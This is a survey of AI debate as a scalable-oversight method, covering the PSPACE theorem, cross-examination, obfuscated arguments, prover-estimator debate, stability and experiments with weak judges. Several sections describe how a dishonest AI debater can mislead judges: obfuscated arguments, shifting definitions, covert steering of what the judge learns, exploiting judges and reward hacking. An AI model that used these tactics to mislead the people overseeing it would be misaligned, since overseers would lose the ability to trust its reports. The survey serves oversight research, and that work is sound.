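P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP contains the problems for which such a program can check a "yes" answer if it receives a suitable witness. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge that will reach the right answer if both debaters play optimally. The proof uses the standard result that we can rewrite every such problem as an alternating series of "there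 is" and "for every".

A debate can be much shorter than the calculation it checks, as when two debaters disagree about a count of primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. She has to state how many lie in each half of the range. Her two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob names a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some simple arithmetic and one primality test, instead of a million tests.

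The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a calculation made up of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks it. For a million operations, the judge reads about 23 bits: 20 to identify the operation Bob points to and 3 to check it.

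However, both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob can name the wrong half only if he can count the primes in it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that any theory of such supervision must also consider what AI systems can learn, and so cautions against the "tempting" inference from the PSPACE theorem that people could supervise these systems on all such problems.

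People may also be worse judges than the program in the theorem. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 and the judge has never studied the subject. After many rounds, the dispute might come down to whether the free functor is unique, given that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. Someone who knows none of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows, but that is a direct step. The judge has to take the three premises as true because neither debater disputed them.

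### Shifting definitions

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that a team at OpenAI ran in 2019 with people as the debaters. They argued about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one, in front of a judge who understood the subject less well. The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. Early free-text debates did not work reliably, even with very able judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored questions or steered the discussion away from their weak points.

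One puzzle is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. It does not, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same amount, while the air weighs almost nothing. A version in the forum thread *Icebergs in Baths* has a railway spike inside the ice. The level then falls, because the spike sinks and pushes aside less water than it did while the ice held it up.

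To prevent evasion, the team introduced a stricter format. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, the opponent raised objections, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge decided the whole debate on the last, narrow disagreement, but dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous words.

In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does displace more water, but that doesn't cause a spill. The water would spill over if the ice and air together displaced more, but they don't. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one could adopt the meaning that made that step true.

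The team's solution was cross-examination. The system saves a copy of each debater whenever that debater makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which has no information about what was said after it was saved.

Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debater who claims that there are five primes up to 10, of which two are "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, that range contains two primes, but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the range contains only 7. The copy has to choose a meaning without knowing which point the opponent will attack. The opponent can then attack whichever claim is false under that meaning. If the copy answers differently on different occasions, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

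*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) suggests asking the same model again after removing the earlier messages of the debate from its input. This is easy with language models, but human debaters could only approximate it, for example by replaying the debate when an answer surprised the opponent.

A small experiment by Irving and colleagues had already shown that making the liar commit to an answer helps the honest side. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and revealed six pixels in total to a third program, the judge. The honest side won 74% of the games when the liar could change its story, and 89% when the liar had to name a false digit at the start.

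In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. A debater can introduce an object far too large to write down, such as a table with 2¹⁰⁰ entries. Without cross-examination, the debater could invent each entry to suit the current dispute. Cross-examination questions copies of the debater that don't know about the dispute, so they have to answer from one fixed table or risk contradicting one another.

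Barnes and colleagues still worried that a debater might find ways to answer evasively. They also worried that training might be unstable, because each debater has to agree with copies of itself but benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is also a copy.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Cross-examination can make debaters specify what they mean, but it cannot reveal what neither of them knows. Barnes ran into this problem when she played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and therefore a longer jet. As the honest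 debater, Barnes was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where.

In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described a general way to construct what they call obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither knows which step is false.

Their simplest recipe uses only logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, for instance that some digit of π, too far along for anyone to calculate, is even. She then makes two claims:

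1. A
2. A → F

In logic, A → F is false only if A is true and F is false. So if A is true, Alice's second claim is false, and if A is false, her first claim is false. Bob knows that exactly one of them is false but has to guess which. Alice can use the same method to defend whichever claim he attacks. If X is the claim he attacks, she picks another statement B that nobody can settle and asserts B → X and (B → X) → X. Both are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false.

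Alice introduces each A and B as a lemma. After ten rounds, her argument has 1,024 possible final claims, only one of which is false. If Bob guesses in every round, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

A judge would probably notice that the digits of π have nothing to do with the question. In a real debate, Alice would pick a relevant subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. It should probably be true if her answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She would argue that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then defend it by choosing another subclaim of this kind. After many rounds, she either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to support her answer easily.

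### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that serves as a test for factoring methods. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors other than itself.

Bob correctly says that the number has factors other than 1 and itself. He runs a standard primality test, and the result is that the number is not prime. To show that the test is reliable, he offers a lemma and argues that it guarantees the result is correct. Alice says that the number has no such factors. She picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims seem equally plausible.

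Bob knows that at least one of Alice's claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could keep halving the range and find a factor in about 1,000 rounds. Alice can likewise say that one of the steps in Bob's proof must be false without knowing which. However far they expand the two arguments, one debater asserts a claim and the other says only that it has a small chance of being wrong.

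Barnes and Christiano don't think that this particular example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and Bob might convince the judge that finding a mistake in his proof would be much easier than factoring the number. The judge could then treat Alice's failure to find a mistake as good evidence that there isn't one, and give little weight to Bob's failure to find a factor. A judge could also refuse to accept arguments like Alice's. Barnes conceded to Filan that a correctness proof for a primality test is fairly short, so the judge could check it. The example is a problem only if Bob's proof is also too long to check.

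### The physics arguments

The physics questions seemed more worrying. Barnes and Christiano constructed obfuscated arguments about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, and as far as they could tell, they could do the same for every physics question they had been studying.

In a common version of the ball puzzle, the string winds around a post as the ball circles it. The ball's speed stays constant because the string does no work on it, but its angular momentum changes. The forum thread *Angular momentum conservation and energy considerations* contains a tempting argument that the ball speeds up, which assumes that angular momentum is constant and so halving the radius doubles the speed. Anyone who knows that the angular momentum changes can identify the false premise at once.

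In the obfuscated arguments, by contrast, it was unclear at the early branches which half contained the mistake. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find it without examining every claim.

This evidence is fairly weak because the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works, but had written a number of such arguments and judged by eye that it probably would. The physics debates therefore make the problem plausible, but they don't show how often a dishonest debater would succeed.

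### Why the judge can't tell the difference

Suppose an argument contains 1,000 claims and exactly one is false. A judge who checks ten at random will find it 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, all ten checks pass, as they would for a sound argument. A judge who started with even odds that the argument was sound would be only about 50.3% confident after all ten passed.

Small doubts about individual steps also add up. If an argument has thirty independent steps and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 96% per step, it is about 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore cast serious doubt on a sound argument without strongly disputing any particular step.

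Barnes and Christiano saw this in two honest arguments that they had partly written out. Each was less than half complete but already contained around 30 claims. In the debaters' largest disagreement about a final claim, the honest debater put its probability at nearly 100% and the dishonest debater put it at 96%. A judge who was 95% sure of a true claim would have sided with the dishonest debater's estimate. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

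The judge therefore faces the same situation whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater presents a long argument and says a flaw is unlikely, while the other says there is probably a flaw but cannot find it. Obfuscated arguments win if the judge accepts every argument that nobody can refute, but if the judge rejects an argument whenever the opponent suspects a hidden flaw, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw, and frequent draws would make debate useless for training.

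Other features of obfuscated arguments don't reliably identify them, because honest arguments can share those features. Obfuscated arguments don't reflect how the debater reached the answer, but an honest expert may also have relied on intuition and have to construct a different argument for the judge. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on every step being right, but this is also true of many honest arguments. An experienced physicist may find an argument suspicious because problems of that kind usually have a simpler solution. That judgement comes from solving many problems, so it may be hard to justify to someone who hasn't.

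### Small or robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may be trustworthy only for arguments that are small or robust. An argument is small enough if the debaters could find a single flaw by searching through it. But if they can check every step, they could also write out the whole argument and have a model check it, without an elaborate debate.

An argument is robust if its conclusion holds unless many of its claims are false. Suppose again that there are 1,000 claims, but the conclusion fails only if at least 100 of them are false. Whenever the conclusion is wrong, ten random checks then have about a 65% chance of finding a false claim, and 44 checks about a 99% chance. By contrast, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that rests on a majority of 50 out of 99 papers, which a single bad paper would reverse. Newer protocols,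 such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), rely on a similar idea of robustness.

Debaters limited to polynomial time can justify trust only in conclusions in MA, not in all of PSPACE. MA contains the problems with complete proofs of polynomial length that a judge can check in polynomial time using random choices. Debate could still help people with arguments they couldn't check unaided, but no longer with exponentially large arguments.

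This limit especially restricts arguments that depend on new concepts. Barnes and Christiano note that experts may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The experts' concepts shorten their reasoning. Without those concepts, the argument may become much longer, as proofs do without lemmas, and each extra step could be false. If a debater uses the concepts anyway, the judge needs a reason to trust them, and the only reason the debater can offer may be that they have worked well in the past.

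## Do newer debate protocols remove that weakness?

Newer protocols can stop a debater from benefiting from a flaw that nobody can find, but they do this by restricting which arguments an honest debater can win with. Doubly-efficient debate requires a complete argument that people could check step by step. Prover-estimator debate lets debaters leave most of the argument unwritten, but it may reject a correct argument that depends on too many claims all being true at once.

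### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* instead presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge needs far less.

The task is a computation that may include questions of human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The theory treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. Classical theorems about checking a single untrusted prover can fail when a computation includes an oracle, so the protocol uses two competing debaters.

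Suppose Alice claims that a computation of T steps ends in "yes". The computation's state at any moment is all the information needed to continue it.

1. Alice writes down the state halfway through.
2. Bob runs the computation himself and says which half contains an error.
3. Alice writes down the middle state of that half, and they repeat.
4. When only one step is left, the judge checks it, putting at most one question to a person.

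This is the same halving as in the debate about counting primes, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. Bob always knows which half to choose because he can rerun every step. In the debate about RSA-2048, he would have had to factor the number to know which half to choose.

The theorem also covers tasks in which Alice introduces a witness, such as a research plan and a reason to think it will work. The debate is then about whether the witness passes a check. The theorem assumes that the honest debater already has the witness, so it doesn't limit how hard the witness is to find. It also assumes that someone with access to human judgement could verify the witness in polynomial time.

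The paper also assumes that the debaters can predict what people would say, whereas a real person answers when the judge consults the oracle. It acknowledges that this may overestimate the debaters' ability.

Another version allows for disagreement among people. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and predicts that three quarters of raters would find a certain flaw in one study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of raters and compares their answers with the prediction. This version works only if small errors in the predictions have a limited effect on the final result. If an error can change the result's probability by up to K times the error's size, the number of questions people must answer grows as K².

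Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments because both debaters can check every step of Alice's argument. The forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long to produce. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, each a shortcut it learned in training, and justifying each shortcut to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full argument then has about a million steps. If Alice justified only the shortcut that Bob disputes, the debaters would need about 2,000 steps. But Bob may not know which shortcut is wrong, so obfuscated arguments are possible again.

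The post explores letting Bob test Alice on related problems that he has constructed from known answers. With factoring, he might multiply two primes he chose and ask Alice where the factors lie. According to the post, this works in some cases and fails in others.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025 to make this kind of recursion safe. Alice, the prover, breaks a question into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only has to say how likely each is to be true:

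1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then lists subclaims whose answers would settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the question. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
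5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate continues with Bob's estimate for it.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Alice gains whatever Bob loses. Suppose Bob says a claim is 90% likely, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply only 60%. If Alice says 90% is too high, she gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight that increases each round.

Now suppose that Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to be true. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that one of the ten is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the original claim no chance. These estimates are consistent because Bob gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. If he had to treat the subclaims as independent,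 the 90% estimates would imply a 35% chance that all ten were true.

Alice must now pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's 90% is too low or too high. If she says too low and a person then checks the subclaim, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Saying too high also averages zero. She could gain on average only if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is. The theorem lets Bob consult Alice's own model, so he can use what she knows.

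The theorem compares Alice's average payoff when she is honest with her average payoff when she answers some questions incorrectly. Let d be the number of times the debate breaks a claim into subclaims, and let ρ (rho) measure how sensitive her arguments are to errors. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim receives a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to about 80% of that amount. Training that rewards her for winning should therefore favour correct answers.

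This Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice if each claim has few subclaims. The bound on his computation grows at least eightfold with every extra subclaim, and with ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion. Also, the theorem proves only that such a Bob exists. The proof constructs him with a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could use it to train him.

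### What stability requires

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability, which limits how much small errors about the subclaims can affect the conclusion. The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has a new definition.

Let z be the true answers to the subclaims and M(z) the conclusion that follows from them. Let z′ be a set of answers with random errors, which may be correlated. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε above 0:

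If P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε.

In words, if each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ% chance of changing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With 12 studies, 8 are favourable, and the claim fails if 2 of those are wrong. If we choose those 2 at random, each favourable study has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the claim always fails, so ρ must be at least 4. No other pattern of errors does more damage, so 4 is enough. The value of ρ is the same for 1,200 studies.

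An argument that needs all 12 of its subclaims fails this standard. If we pick one subclaim at random and make it wrong, each has only a 1 in 12 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so the argument's ρ is 12.

Under the protocol's reward rule, Bob can do better by lying about such an argument if the designers have set the weights for a ρ of 4. Suppose that Alice is right, that her claim needs 12 subclaims, and that each of these needs 12 more. Bob falsely says that her claim has no chance of being true. To stay consistent, he says that exactly one of the 12 subclaims is false, which gives each of them an 11 in 12 chance of being true. When Alice picks one, he spreads his remaining doubt over the next 12, giving each a 143 in 144 chance. Alice can then expose an error of only 1/144, which is less than the 1/64 an honest Bob would have had to give her.

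Bob should give the same estimates if one of the 144 final claims is false and nobody can find it. Because the protocol can't distinguish the two cases, it protects the judge from obfuscated arguments but also rejects correct arguments of this form.

### Does one decisive lemma make an argument unstable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't work out ρ for an argument that rests on a single lemma or construction, but we can calculate it from their definition:

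| What the conclusion needs | Lowest ρ |
| --- | --- |
| One subclaim, and nothing else | 1 |
| A lemma L, and the step from L to the conclusion | 2 |
| An auxiliary object that exists, has a certain property and yields the conclusion | 3 |
| All the steps of a six-step proof | 6 |
| All the steps of either of two six-step proofs | 6 |

By this calculation, relying on one decisive lemma doesn't by itself make an argument unstable. If nothing else matters, the conclusion is exactly as uncertain as the lemma. Instability comes from needing many subclaims at once. A second proof doesn't help, because the definition lets Bob suppose that whenever one proof fails, the other does too.

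The lemma also needs a proof, and ρ applies again every time the debate breaks a claim down. If a debate repeatedly halves a million-step proof, and both halves must be right each time, ρ is only 2, but there are about 20 rounds of halving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, where d is the number of rounds. Here that is 2²⁰, or about a million, which is no better than checking every step. A short argument with one decisive lemma could therefore be stable enough, but a long proof in which every step is necessary probably would not be.

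This fits the authors' view that mathematical proofs may depend too precisely on individual subclaims. They suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

A new definition raises a different problem, because the theorem assumes that every subclaim has a right answer and that people can judge the final ones. If Alice defines her own concept, she has to reduce it to questions that people understand, and stability doesn't guarantee that she can.

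### What the protocol leaves open

Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several other gaps. They don't know whether a better protocol could do without stability. Their guarantee concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still favour the wrong side in a particular debate. People may make systematic errors, and debaters may hide information in the subclaims they choose. It is also unclear how to implement the protocol with language models, although the authors recommend training Bob several times as often as Alice.

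Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether we can count on having two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. They show that a single untrusted prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result doesn't change when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their protocol for this case that uses the fewest oracle queries needs on the order of 1/ε, or roughly a hundred for a tolerance of 1%, up to a constant factor. It is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

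Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, without such a condition, no single-prover protocol of this kind works for all computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Fragile arguments are therefore a problem with one prover as well as two, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from the details of prover-estimator debate.

Chen and colleagues suggest improving robustness by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This would reduce errors of judgement, but it wouldn't help if everyone believed a false lemma that was key to a proof.

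Even a perfect protocol would be only one part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* rests on four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest once in use, and that its users can tolerate some errors. The theorems about protocols mainly support the second claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the full sketch has "a lot more holes to fill".

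### Steering what else the judge learns

A judge can reach the right verdict and still receive information that a debater has covertly added. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater could do so honestly while choosing evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

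Holland and colleagues' theorems concern a simpler case, in the version of doubly-efficient debate where Alice reports probabilities. To reveal a hidden yes-or-no fact, Alice shifts every probability up by a small amount Δ if the fact is true, and down by Δ if it is false. They prove that below a certain Δ, an honest Bob almost never has grounds to object, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of its normal value. Meanwhile, the transcript's information about the fact grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of rounds, until it reaches a fixed share of all there is to know about it. This assumes that no step is almost certain to go one way and that the hidden fact was uncertain to begin with.

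The permitted shifts are tiny. Even when the computation is least sensitive to errors, Δ must be below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million rounds. The result also measures what someone could infer from the transcript, not whether a judge would notice it or be misled.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object to the average shift over many rounds. Over a long enough window, this reduces the biased Alice's chance of winning to less than 1%, but it gives the judge more work. It also doesn't stop a debater from choosing which true lemmas to present.

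### Learning from an unfamiliar judge

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026) asks whether debaters can learn to give right answers when they don't know in advance how the judge decides. The debaters get a series of questions and see the judge's verdicts, but never the true answers.

One theorem gives the lowest limit on mistakes that debaters can guarantee when they cooperate to learn the right answers and don't choose at random. This limit depends on the set of judges they might face. Another theorem uses a constructed example in which cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while competing debaters that each use a sensible strategy can be wrong half the time. In this example, every possible judge agrees on the right answer to all questions but one, but a debater can secure the right verdict only by guessing which argument the judge will accept. The example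 proves that competition can be worse for learning, but not that it usually is.

The remaining results concern judges who make mistakes. For any d above 1, there are cases where cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answers apart from k false ones, the number of extra mistakes can stay close to k. A judge's errors may therefore cause debaters to make many extra mistakes, and those errors are likely to be most common when a lemma or definition is new to the judge.

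## What have experiments with weaker judges shown?

The theorems about debate assume that both debaters play well and that the judge can settle the last point in dispute. To test less ideal participants, researchers have a strong model argue about questions whose answers the researchers already know, with a person or a weaker model as the judge. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. In many of these experiments the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it scores only 50%.

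### Quoting from a hidden text

The debates that Barnes and Christiano analysed were about physics puzzles, but most experiments in the next few years used reading comprehension, with debaters who could read an article or story that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early results. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate between models could help too.

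In these experiments the judge mainly lacks information, which the debaters supply by quoting. Kenton and colleagues also gave the participants a tool that automatically checks whether a quoted passage occurs in the article, so a debater gains nothing by inventing a quotation. Debaters can still mislead by choosing what to quote, but success depends on finding existing text, not on thinking of a lemma or a new concept.

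Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including some in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw, such as school mathematics, logic exercises and difficult science questions. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but it didn't always pass the harder test of beating a judge who answered alone. When the debaters could read an article hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. When nothing was hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. The mathematics and logic tasks mostly call for direct steps. Some of the science questions may need an original idea, but the results don't separate those from the rest.

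The researchers also looked at cases where the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers. In debate, they noticed many more of the wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of the right ones.

### Facts that the judge doesn't know

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments. One had to consistently defend a false position, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. This required it to make false claims, so the experiments test introduced claims, though these concern ordinary facts.

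The share of judges who chose the correct statement out of two rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. Consultancy brought no improvement. The gain from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

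When models were the judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. In groups of identical model judges, correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than incorrect minorities corrected theirs.

### Critics of programs and puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) used tasks whose answers do introduce something new. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, then a single grid to transform in the same way. The puzzle never states the rule, so the solver has to introduce one as a hypothesis. A program is also a new object, but a single input on which it fails is enough to show that it is wrong.

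In the debates, a proposer gave an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. Both then argued for two rounds, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defended the answer without a critic. In a third condition, the judge saw only the answer and the critic's first statement. The accuracies in the table are calculated from the judges' error rates.

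| Debaters | Judge | Task | Consultancy | Debate | One critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 69.7% | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 80.5% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 81.9% | 83.1% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 76.4% | 77.6% | 77.4% |

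Debate clearly helped the first three judges, and a single critique helped them about as much. On the paper's main measure, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, their scores rose by 14 to 16 percentage points. The other two judges showed no significant gain. Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and that the judge has to check what the critic says instead of just summarising it.

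One programming problem gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's program treated any s from n upwards as possible. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when every other node is a child of the root. The judge rederived this and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest total for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, and the judge rejected the program. Without the critic, the same judge had rerun only the problem's examples and one trivial case, and had approved the program.

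The judge gpt-oss-20B handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0. The judge replied that the program had a special case for n = 0, which was false, and approved the program with 99% confidence. In a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge had done some checking of its own in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates.

The puzzles show more directly how judges handle an introduced hypothesis. In at least 89% of the cases where judges approved a wrong grid, they had adopted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against it instead of against the puzzle. In one consultancy, the consultant claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, some mirrored. The judge confirmed that the grid fitted this description and approved it, although 165 cells were wrong. One of the puzzle's examples contradicted the rule, but the judge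 never checked the rule against that example. In the debate about the same puzzle, the critic questioned the repeated copies and then dropped the point, but the judge checked it against all five examples and rejected the grid.

The proposer's rule can mislead the critic too. Among critics who wrongly endorsed an answer, between 85% and 100% had made the same mistake as the judges. Debate therefore helps against a false hypothesis only if the critic reasons without assuming it, but a critic trained on the same data as the proposer may find the same rule natural.

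Elasky and colleagues also tried mathematics but left it out of the main study because a flawed argument can still reach the right answer. In one pilot debate, the proposer had to find the largest value of a ratio over a whole class of sequences. The proposer claimed, without real proof, that the ratio is largest when the sequence falls by the same amount at every step. Everything else depended on this lemma, but the critic accepted it and went on to the arithmetic. The final answer was correct, so a benchmark that grades only answers would have counted the debate as a success for both debaters.

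The authors state several limits. Five pairings are too few to establish a general law. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14 points to about 7, because the judge did better under consultancy. With a judge as large as the debaters, the gain fell to about 3. Another model, Claude Opus, classified the judges' behaviour, and no person checked its labels. The study measured only how well judges rate answers, not what happens when a model trains on the ratings. Carro and colleagues cite two other experiments from 2026 that trained models through debate. In one, accuracy in mathematics rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended.

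A less adversarial format may suit very weak judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step and present the judge with a consensus. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for two stronger ones. However, if both models accept the same false lemma, the judge sees no sign of the error in their consensus.

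### Accepting an answer without seeing how the model reached it

Outside experiments, a person often has only one model's answer and no critic. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when the person may accept it without knowing how the model reached it. The person can ask for supporting details and check them. The conditions, slightly simplified, are:

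1. The claim is definitely true or false, and it stays fixed during the review.
2. Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies.
3. The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability.
4. A true claim always passes if the model replies adequately and the person makes no mistake.
5. The person rejects the claim after one failed check, and accepts it only when the passed checks reach a threshold set in advance.

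Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In the worst case, every botched check ends in a pass. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

If r is the same for every check, a false claim survives n checks with a probability of at most rⁿ. The person can keep the risk of accepting a false claim below 5% by choosing a large enough n. But a true claim can also fail any of the checks. If the model replies adequately with probability a, the guaranteed minimum probability that a true claim survives all n checks is only (ac)ⁿ.

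Zhang and colleagues use the example of a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule must meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks one at random each time. If exactly one requirement fails, a check misses it 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. With c at 0.9, r is 0.991, and the organiser needs 332 checks to bring the risk below 5%, over three times as many as checking every requirement once. After that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is practically zero.

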